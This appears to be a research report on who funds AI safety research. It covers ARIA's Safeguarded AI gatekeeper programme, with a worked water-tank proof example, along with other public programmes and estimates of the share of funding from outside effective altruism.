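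Public research funders usually ask panels of academics to rank proposals. ARIA instead hires a scientist, engineer or entrepreneur as programme director and lets that person choose a problem, design a programme around it and stop projects that aren't working. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed Safeguarded AI and ran it until 2026. Shortlisted applicants to the programme's first call could expect to meet him before the final selection, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*.

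A director can fund an idea that a panel would find too strange, and can change plans within a week. But a research group funded this way depends on one person's judgement and on that person staying in the job.

ARIA can cover a project's full costs. It can also pay individuals without the backing of a university or company, which the Alignment Project could not do. But individuals received only 0.3% of the research money ARIA awarded in 2025–26, compared with 38% for universities and 28.5% for nonprofits.

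### A guarantee for a water tank

Dalrymple's proposal had three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of the part of the world that an AI system can affect, including what is uncertain about it. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of harm. A *proof certificate* is an argument that the AI's plan meets the specification if the world model is right. A separate program checks the certificate, and the AI's plan goes ahead only if the certificate passes.

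Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI can be far more capable than the checker without anyone having to trust the AI. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" and hoped it would give AI the kind of safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump for a town's water tank. The water level is *x* centimetres. Each minute the AI adds *u* centimetres of water, anywhere from 0 to 6, and the town uses *d* centimetres. Nobody knows *d* in advance, but it always lies between 2 and 4. The world model is a single line:

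new level = *x* + *u* − *d*

The specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 90 cm. After one minute, the lowest possible level is *x* + *u* − 4 and the highest is *x* + *u* − 2. The AI's choice is therefore safe if

14 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 92 − *x*

If the level is 12 cm, the AI has to add at least 2 cm. If it proposes 1 cm, the level could fall to 9 cm, so the checker rejects the choice and a simple backup controller takes over. A safe choice always exists, because the pump can add the required 4 cm when the level is 10 cm and can stay off when the level is 90 cm. If the level starts in the safe range and every choice passes the check, it will stay there indefinitely. The checker does only a little arithmetic and requires no information about how the AI works.

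Real demand has no strict limits, so a realistic guarantee would involve probabilities. Suppose the chance that demand leaves the 2–4 cm range is at most one in a million in any minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of a failure that day is at most 0.144%, or about one in 700. Over a year, the same calculation only guarantees that the chance is below 53%, which is too weak to be reassuring, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on the numbers in the model.

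### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection to Safeguarded AI is that its proofs cover only a mathematical model of the real system. A proof that the water in a tank will stay above 10 cm may be correct at every step, but the level may still fall below that if a pipe bursts and the tank loses 20 cm in a minute. A water tank is also easy to model, whereas nobody has equations for how voters respond to a persuasive chatbot, or for everything a biologist might do with its advice. A highly capable AI might also find gaps in the mathematical model before the model's designers do.

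Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes several ways to limit the problem. A model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for more than will really happen, and it can include uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's current thesis for the programme, also proposes monitors that detect when events fall outside what the model allows, so that a backup controller can take over. And because the model's assumptions are written down, people can inspect them, which they can't do with the assumptions implicit in a neural network.

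However, a very cautious model often makes the proof impossible. If the designers of the water tank allowed for demand of up to 8 cm a minute, no controller could be guaranteed to keep the tank from running dry, because the pump adds at most 6 cm. A monitor helps with a burst pipe if there is still time to react, but it is hard to say what it should watch for when the AI's output is advice.

These replies are convincing for engineered systems but much less so for a general-purpose assistant. The best evidence comes from software, where engineers can model the code itself precisely. DARPA, the American military's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme called HACMS that used formal proofs to protect vehicles' software against hackers. According to Ammann, the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The method might therefore protect a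 power grid from a badly behaved AI without improving the AI's own behaviour.

### Who got the money

ARIA's first call offered £3.5 million for theoretical research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 teams, which would average about £160,000 each if ARIA spent the full amount. Sixteen of the teams are based at universities, and independent researchers lead two of the others. The teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, because a model of a system such as a power grid has to combine physics, software and human decisions.

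Few of these people would have called themselves AI safety researchers. An exception is Vanessa Kosoy, whose project at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience was titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". ARIA's *Funded projects* marks hers and at least six other theory projects as closed.

A second call offered £14.2 million for a software platform and its user interfaces, with three to six teams expected, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's public funding notice, *ARIA*. ARIA also invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study who should decide which risks are acceptable.

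The applications part of the programme was meant to show that the method worked outside a laboratory. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams, two of them led from Oxford. For one of the programme's projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. The awards that ARIA (2025) lists under Safeguarded AI include £994,424 to Zeroth Research for 15 months and £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre for three months.

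ARIA planned to award the largest single grant, £18 million, to one nonprofit that would train AI systems to build the world models and proofs. ARIA said the winner would need strong safeguards to keep its decisions in line with the public interest, and that Yoshua Bengio would support the work as scientific director. The award could have created a sizeable new safety organisation, whereas grants from the Alignment Project were capped at £1 million.

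### The £18 million grant that nobody won

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. Shortly before applications closed in 2025, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities he had planned to fund.

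In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled that he hadn't realised he could stop the competition until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call, and the competition ended.

This was probably the right decision if Dalrymple's forecast was correct. A conventional funder might have spent the £18 million anyway because it had already announced the competition. The decision was still bad for the applicants, who had put months into plans written for one funder.

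In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as its director. Kathleen Fisher, who had created HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive in February.

Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, moved the £18 million into the tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped Dalrymple's political goal of using successful demonstrations to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with its software.

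### Is it still AI safety research?

ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The teams use AI to help write software with machine-checked proofs that it has certain security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. Their aims include containing AI agents, which is clearly safety research, and protecting code on millions of Android phones, which is closer to ordinary cybersecurity.

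The OpenAI Foundation's cyber-resilience programme raises the same difficulty, and the two should be treated the same way. A broad count can include all £59 million of Safeguarded AI, but a strict count should exclude most of the £22 million, leaving around £37 million.

ARIA's actual spending is harder to determine. The sums announced for theory, the platform, cybersecurity and the redirected machine-learning money total £57.7 million, excluding the first applications teams and the social scientists. This suggests that ARIA has promised nearly all of the programme's money. But according to Innovate UK Business Connect, it was still inviting new cybersecurity teams in the autumn, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, so some earlier calls probably cost less than advertised.

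Across all its programmes, ARIA had active research agreements worth £514.1 million in March 2026, but had spent only £145 million on research in the previous two years. Safeguarded AI ends in December 2027. Ammann has raised the possibility of another call for applications that year, without committing to one.

### Dalrymple and the AI safety community

ARIA is a funder outside effective altruism, since taxpayers fund it and it answers to Parliament. But when one person sets the agenda, that person's connections to effective altruism matter more than those of an adviser at Schmidt Sciences.

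Alignment researchers followed Dalrymple's work from the beginning. When he published his plan in February 2024, simeon c (2024) wrote in the LessWrong post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that Dalrymple would grant between £10 million and £50 million over three years to pursue his own research agenda. According to ARIA's biography of him, Dalrymple spent five years developing that agenda, held a senior engineering job at Twitter and helped invent Filecoin, a cryptocurrency. Agustín Martínez Suñé, the programme's science and technology lead, helps run a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers.

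This is good evidence that Dalrymple's ideas were familiar to the AI risk community, but it doesn't show that effective altruists paid for his work or influenced his choice of grantees. Most of the theory teams are led by university mathematicians and computer scientists whose fields long predate the movement's interest in AI.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second large programme on AI, Scaling Trust, has a budget of £49.8 million, according to ARIA. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, wants AI agents to be able to negotiate and do business for people without cheating or being cheated. For example, a company's purchasing agent might need to prove to a supplier's agent that it has permission to spend £10,000 without revealing that it would have paid £15,000.

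Much of the programme will centre on a competition with several million pounds in prizes. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes an "Arena", a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run small businesses, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams can apply for £100,000 to £3 million to build open-source tools or do basic research, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter.

The first teams include Amanda Prorok's at Cambridge, which hides identifying marks in robots' movements so that others can verify which program controls them (ARIA's *Funded projects* calls this watermarking). Two theory teams apply ideas from cryptography to AI. Their topics include "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof along with each answer, an approach close to Safeguarded AI's original aim.

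In *Scaling Trust*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, ARIA (2026) wrote that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage. A strict count of AI safety funding should therefore leave out the whole £49.8 million.

A broad count of AI safety funding could reasonably include work on self-proving models and tools for monitoring agents, since Schmidt Sciences and its partners call very similar research "multi-agent safety". The Institute for Decentralized AI has won grants from both Scaling Trust and the AI Safety Fund. But without the size of each award, any figure between zero and the full budget would be a guess, though the lower end is more plausible.

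### AI Forge and other public programmes

The newest American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic research in American universities. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also takes part. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three subjects: interpretability, robustness against attackers, and AI control (keeping untrustworthy models within limits). All three would fit a call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences or Coefficient Giving.

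The programme's purpose is different, though. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) presents it as a way to achieve national security breakthroughs that private companies neglect because they have no immediate commercial use. To agree on the research problems, the organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, according to DARPA (2026). They plan to update the list of problems every six months.

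AI Forge's second round offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year, Manifund reports. That is roughly four times the average grant in Schmidt Sciences' first round, over a shorter period. Abstracts were due by 6 November 2026. Only American universities could apply, so an independent nonprofit such as Redwood Research, which has worked on AI control for years, could not lead a bid.

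NSF had already funded safety research through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that it launched in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism, contributed part of the money as a partner, so only NSF's share counts as funding from outside the movement.

Canada set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute does its own research and funds outside researchers through the research organisation CIFAR, so only part of its budget is comparable to a grant programme. The European Union funds AI research mostly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Horizon Europe's projects on "trustworthy" AI can be about privacy, fairness or loss of control, so a total for safety would depend mainly on who classified them.

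### What public agencies want from safety research

Funders rooted in effective altruism and public agencies agree most about technical research. Both will fund academics to study how models work internally or how to prevent them from doing damage. They differ over why the work matters and who should benefit.

Public agencies have to show a benefit to their own country. Applicants to Scaling Trust have a stronger case if they spend more than half of a project's costs in Britain. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said AI Forge will "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for American national security. An EA-rooted funder worried about catastrophe might see faster progress in AI as a drawback of the research, or even a reason not to fund it.

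Coefficient Giving makes many of its AI grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Astralis, whose classification is unclear, funds AI safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. A programme designed with American intelligence agencies seems very unlikely to fund such work there.

The gap is widest on whether to restrict AI. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include off-switches, speed limits for AI development and certification of data centres. Neither ARIA nor AI Forge offers money to campaign for such rules. ARIA came closest with Dalrymple's hope that the world would agree to release powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, but it gave up on that after two years.

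## What share of the money comes from outside effective altruism

Nobody keeps a complete account of who pays for AI safety research, so estimating effective altruism's share means adding up the funders one by one. In 2025, roughly 8% to 10% of grant money came from outside the movement, including public research grants. Forecasts of the outside share for 2026 range from 18% to 26%, but most of that is a guess about one funder, the OpenAI Foundation. Without the Foundation, the range is 6% to 14%.

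### Where the numbers come from

The best starting point is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The edition of 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders, estimating what most of them gave in 2025 and forecasting what each will give in 2026. Manifund says the numbers are often best guesses from public information, and some rest on little evidence. The only source given for the $40 million forecast for AISTOF, the pooled fund that publishes no list of its donors, is "private communications". The forecast for GTR, the Berlin fund, is Jan Beckers's €50 million spread over the three to seven years he has allowed for it.

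The forecasts also changed a lot between editions. In the summer, Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy to move $350 million in 2026. It got that figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which grew from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition uses $200 million, from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. If the website's total was right, Longview had already moved $177 million by June, so $200 million for the whole year looks low. The forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rose from $30 million to $64 million, and the evidence for that change was better because SFF had by then published its recommendations.

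Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post, put the database's coverage at $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion. An AI system assigned most of the grants' cause labels, and Manifund (2026) warns that the labels may be wrong. Trace also includes lump-sum guesses for funders that don't report their giving. It lists $47 million for AISTOF since 2023 but links only 9% of that to particular grants. Its 2026 figure for AISTOF is $25 million, $15 million less than the figure in Manifund's bulletin.

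A total taken straight from Trace would tend to understate the outside share, because Manifund probably knows much more about giving inside effective altruism than outside it. Manifund is one of the 13 funders in its own table, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform, and Manifund announced Trace on the movement's main forum. These ties are no reason to suspect the figures, and Manifund publishes Trace's code and data so that others can correct them. But in August, Trace's list of sources had separate entries for Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, SFF, Longview, Macroscopic and Jaan Tallinn, while the only clearly outside funders with entries were Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. ARIA and the American agencies had none.

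### Coefficient Giving's three different totals

Coefficient Giving is so large that any estimate of the share should start with its figures. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

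Manifund's table lists $409 million for 2025 instead of $351 million. Manifund added together two funds from Coefficient's public grants list, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, so $409 million may be too high in that respect.

But the public list is also incomplete. By mid-October it showed about $287 million for 2026 across the two funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The list left out the $160 million for Resolution, the alignment organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. It also left out $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Totals for past years change too, because Coefficient adds grants late and seems to re-date or reclassify others.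 The 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell by $12 million in two weeks.

Schmidt Sciences' $10 million is 1.8% of the 2025 total if we use $409 million for Coefficient and 2.0% if we use $351 million, so the choice of figure barely changes the share. The choice of source matters a lot for the trend, because someone who relied on the public list would conclude that Coefficient's giving had fallen in 2026, when it has roughly tripled.

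### The calculation

The table below sorts Manifund's 13 funders by the origin of their money and leadership. Two are new. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a grant round funded by Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds closed in August.

| Funder | Class | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 forecast ($ million) |
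|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | EA-rooted | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | EA-rooted | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | EA-rooted | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | EA-rooted | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | EA-rooted | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | EA-rooted | 0 | 11 |
| Manifund | EA-rooted | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | EA-rooted | 1.2 | 4 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unclear | no figure | 100 |
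| AISTOF | Unclear | 15 | 40 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Outside | 0 | 250 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Outside | 10 | 20 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Outside | no figure | 10 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The EA-rooted label is least certain for BlueDot and Manifund, since both raise money from several donors. Together they make up 1% of the 2026 total, so reclassifying them would barely change the share from outside effective altruism.

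Schmidt Sciences is the only funder clearly outside effective altruism with a figure for 2025. Its $10 million is 1.8% of $566 million. Adding AISTOF brings the share to 4.4%. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $30 million of that in 2025 and the money counts as outside funding, the share rises to about 9%.

The OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and GTR account for $280 million of the $1.85 billion total for 2026, or 15%. Counting Astralis and AISTOF as outside funders too raises the amount to $420 million, or 23%.

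The OpenAI Foundation accounts for almost 90% of the lower figure. Manifund's figure of $250 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since the Foundation has spoken of only about $130 million for its whole AI resilience programme. If the Foundation gives $130 million and we count all of it as safety funding, the outside share is 9% to 17%. If a quarter of that goes to model safety and we count only that part, the share is 4% to 12%. If the Foundation gives nothing to safety research this year, the share is 2% to 11%, with the 2% coming from Schmidt Sciences and GTR.

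Some of the figures for EA-rooted funders are also too high. Only about $29 million of SFF's $35 million in 2025 went to AI, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its interests, which include animal welfare. But halving Macroscopic's figure would raise the outside share by less than half a percentage point, whereas the guess about the OpenAI Foundation can change it by 13 points.

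### Grants missing from Manifund's table

Manifund's table has no rows for governments or for the AI companies' joint programmes. Manifund lists some of them separately, without adding them up.

ARIA's £59 million programme comes to about $20 million a year if ARIA spends it evenly over four years. The AI Safety Fund awarded $5.2 million in 2025. The AI Security Institute's two programmes of small grants were worth about £9 million, or $12 million, and I count all of it as awarded in 2025, which is a generous assumption. Together these grants add about $37 million, almost four times what Schmidt Sciences gave. They raise the outside share for 2025 to 8%, or 10% with AISTOF included.

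The additions for 2026 are larger:

- The Alignment Project awarded about $36 million.
- ARIA's programme accounts for another $20 million.
- The multi-agent safety fund offers up to $10 million.
- Mercor has committed $5 million.

The total is at most $71 million, because some of the money in the shared funds may already be in Manifund's table or come from EA-rooted funders, and Mercor may take more than a year to spend its $5 million. With the full $71 million, the outside share is 18% to 26%. Every ten $1.5 million awards from AI Forge, the new American programme, would raise the share by a little over half a percentage point.

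The Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, is also missing. Its mix of donors makes it another unclear case, but including it could change that year's share by only about one percentage point.

A wider measure also includes what governments spend on their own safety institutes. Britain's institute probably costs about £80 million ($107 million) a year, and Canada's roughly US$7 million. Outside researchers can't apply for most of this money, so it belongs in a separate row.

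| What the count for 2026 includes | Outside share with $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation | Outside share without the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Funders in Manifund's table | 15–23% | 2–11% |
| Those funders plus public and company grants | 18–26% | 6–14% |
| All of these plus government institutes' own budgets | 23–30% | 12–20% |

The lower number in each range applies if Astralis and AISTOF are counted as EA-rooted, and the higher number applies if they are counted as outside funders. The table excludes Nvidia's computing time because it is in-kind support. It also excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams because the estimate of $32 million a year dates from around 2023 and is too old to use. Including that spending would raise the outside share, perhaps by a lot.

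The middle row is the fairest answer to where a researcher outside government and industry could get a grant. The column without the Foundation is closer to what recipients could see by November 2026.

### Double counting and multi-year grants

Money in this field often passes through several organizations, so adding up their grants can count the same dollars twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. AISTOF gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

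The effect on the share is small. The overlaps we can see come to perhaps $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total. Even if every dollar from Longview, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared in Coefficient's figure, removing all five would raise the outside share in Manifund's table only from 15% to 18%.

Whether grants are counted when they are promised or when they are paid affects the share more. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A count of commitments includes all of this in 2026, although Redwood will spend about half of its grant later and Epoch about two thirds.

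If Coefficient paid half of each year's commitments that year and half the next, its payments in 2026 would be half of $409 million plus half of $1 billion, or about $705 million. The smaller total would raise the outside share from 15% to 18%.

But the OpenAI Foundation also pays in instalments. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so on the same assumption it would pay only $125 million in 2026, and the outside share would fall to 11%. The share may be even lower, because by late September the Foundation had paid only a little over a quarter of the money it had approved across all its programmes. If its safety grants follow the same pattern, it will pay about $67 million in 2026, and the outside share will be 7%.

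Counting commitments therefore overstates a new funder's current spending more than an old one's, because an old funder is still paying out earlier commitments. Commitments may also never be paid. The Navigation Fund, founded by Jed McCaleb, who helped finance SFF's 2021 round, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which would have matched Schmidt Sciences' forecast for 2026. Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialised and that the fund has removed the plan from its website.

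### Is the outside share growing?

On paper, the share of money from outside effective altruism rises from 2% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, according to Manifund's table. Outside funding grows from $10 million to $280 million, while funding from EA-rooted funders grows from $541 million to $1.43 billion.

Almost all of that rise comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, and with public and company grants included, the outside share falls from 8% to 6%. If we count the unclear funders as outside, the share rises from 10% to 14%, but part of that increase is due to the lack of a 2025 figure for Astralis. If we assume $30 million for Astralis that year, the shares for the two years are about equal.

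Outside funders' giving has shrunk relative to that of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) since 2023, although their announcements suggest a more favourable trend. In late 2023, OpenAI, Eric Schmidt and the backers of the AI Safety Fund together offered about $20 million, while Open Philanthropy was spending $46 million a year on AI safety. In 2024, the Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund's first round were worth up to $14 million, about 8% of what Coefficient committed that year. In 2025, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund awarded about $15 million, or 4% of Coefficient's commitments. The percentage fell because Coefficient doubled its giving while outside funders gave about the same amount in both years.

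One reason is speed. Coefficient has cut steps from its approval process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after first talking with him, while the Alignment Project took about five months to choose its grantees. Governments have good reasons for slower procedures, since they must show that they treated applicants fairly, but a funder that wants to triple its giving in a year can't spend five months on every decision.

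Coefficient says that it is now limited more by staff time than by money. It also expects new donors, and it is growing partly so that its grantees will be ready to use those donors' money. The new donors might reduce Coefficient's share of the funding. In July 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

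### How firm is the Anthropic money?

The largest expected source of new money is Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or about 60 times the total in Manifund's table for 2026. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave a lower figure for the same pledge because it used the latest private share price.

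The founders can also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

Employees' gifts are likely to arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction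 now and choose charities later, with no legal deadline for paying the money out.

The most certain part of this money is in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, because the company has already transferred the shares. The fund holds a 5% stake in Anthropic, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not published a timetable for its grants.

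It is also unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety research. Of Anthropic's recent commitments, $200 million is for work on AI and jobs, $150 million pays for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, and $50 million is for charities around San Francisco. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending, not research. Pollard found nonprofits preparing for gifts to causes from global health to wild animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

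The money will be just as hard to classify. The Public Benefit Fund is company money, so under the rule used here it comes from outside effective altruism, whatever its staff believe. The founders' gifts are harder to classify. Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, discussed on a car journey which charitable causes could do the most good. That is effective altruism's central question, but the conversation doesn't show who will advise them on their giving now. Some money with roots in effective altruism has also depended on Anthropic's success, since Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it.

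The outside share could change a lot depending on whether the founders' money counts as EA-rooted. Suppose they gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety research over ten years. That would be $1.1 billion a year, more than Manifund expects from Coefficient in 2026. Adding it to Manifund's table as EA-rooted money would lower the outside share from 15% to 9%, while adding it as outside money would raise the share to 47%.

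## What would be left if effective-altruist money stopped

If every EA-rooted funder stopped making new grants on 1 January 2027 but paid everything it had already promised, most grant funding for AI safety research would eventually end, because outside funders supply at most about a quarter of it. This would be less disruptive than the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, whose grantees lost money they were counting on. Because outside money goes mainly to a few kinds of work, some researchers would barely be affected while others would lose their jobs.

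The table gives a rough forecast for six kinds of work. The waiting times are guesses, based mostly on how long funders have taken in the past.

| Type of work | Who pays now | Likeliest outside replacement | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Their employers | None needed | No gap |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | None needed | No gap |
| University projects | Public agencies, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving | Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, AI Forge | 5 to 12 months |
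| Independent research nonprofits | Mainly Coefficient Giving | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's fund and staff | Late 2027 or after |
| Training programmes | Mainly Coefficient Giving | AI companies that hire the graduates | Unknown |
| Policy groups | Coefficient Giving, SFF, a few general foundations | General foundations | A year or more, and longer for advocacy |

### Company, government and university research

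Company safety teams and government institutes would carry on, and would notice the change mainly in recruitment. Britain's institute might find it easier to keep its researchers, since well-funded nonprofits now compete for them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions two of the training programmes it has supported. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and BlueDot Impact has trained over 4,500 people, including staff at the British institute and major AI companies. Without these programmes, employers would have to train more recruits themselves, which the companies at least can afford.

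Grants from outside effective altruism fit universities best. A university already pays the professor and owns the building, so a funder can pay for a single project without committing to more. In early 2025, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 for work on "zero-knowledge" audits, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. These audits could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. Later that year, the University of Illinois also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund. A computer scientist who lost Open Philanthropy's support could reasonably hope to win a grant from the AI Safety Fund, or apply to Schmidt Sciences or AI Forge, but a doctoral student might not be able to wait ten months for a decision.

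Some university grants are less independent of effective-altruist money than they look, because they come from organizations that Open Philanthropy has funded. The research nonprofit FAR.AI makes grants to academics such as Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. The money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, pays for technical projects at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere through its *Foundational Research Grants*. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

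### Nonprofits, training programmes and policy groups

Independent nonprofits need general operating support, which funders outside effective altruism rarely offer. Redwood Research, for example, would find it hard to replace the money from Coefficient Giving, which has promised it more than $70 million over two years, or more than $35 million a year. Grants in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call usually go up to $5 million, or about $1.7 million a year for a three-year project. Redwood would need at least 21 of these grants at once, each for a separate project with a 10% limit on indirect costs. The OpenAI Foundation could easily replace the whole sum, but it has not yet given safety researchers a way to apply.

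Redwood would have until 2028 to look for other funding. People early in their careers and people testing an idea for a new organisation usually have short grants, so they would run out of money first. EA Funds says its new Transformative AI Fund will be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure." Public agencies can't easily promise any of those things, and most programmes outside effective altruism expect applicants to have an institution and a finished plan.

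Training programmes have no obvious funder outside effective altruism. OpenAI's student fellowship seems to have ended after one round. AI companies have a good reason to pay for training, because they hire many of the graduates, but the courses they fund might concentrate on methods they already use.

The effect on policy groups would vary more. Coefficient has funded AI security work at RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Both are established think tanks with other donors, so they would probably lose some projects but survive. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looks more vulnerable. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it about $3 million in general support and another $441,613 for field-building. General foundations do sometimes pay for AI policy research, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists support for CSET. Funding for advocacy would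 be harder to replace. A government is unlikely to pay a group to lobby it, Schmidt Sciences rules out political activity in at least one of its calls for proposals, and a campaign for stricter rules on AI companies would lose credibility if those companies funded it.

### FAR.AI's five funders

FAR.AI appears to have spread its risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI wrote that this diversified funding would help it "weather funding environment changes".

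However, almost all of the money seems to have come from one of the five. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a third-party copy of Coefficient's grant record, lists a single grant of $28,675,000 over three years, made in September 2025. The share is

$28.675 million ÷ $30 million = 95.6%

FAR.AI gave its total as "over" $30 million, so this share is the most that the one grant could represent. If the total were $32 million, the share would be 90%. Coefficient had also made an earlier grant that April, which would raise its overall share.

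The other four supporters therefore contributed little of the total, and only two of them, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, are clearly outside effective altruism. If each gave FAR.AI its average grant, about $370,000 and $473,000 respectively, together they supplied around $840,000, or 3% of the total.

This comparison slightly understates the smaller funders' share, because Coefficient's grant covers three years and theirs probably cover one or two. Coefficient's grant is worth $9.6 million a year. If FAR.AI spent all the other money, about $1.3 million, in one year, Coefficient would provide 88% of that year's funding.

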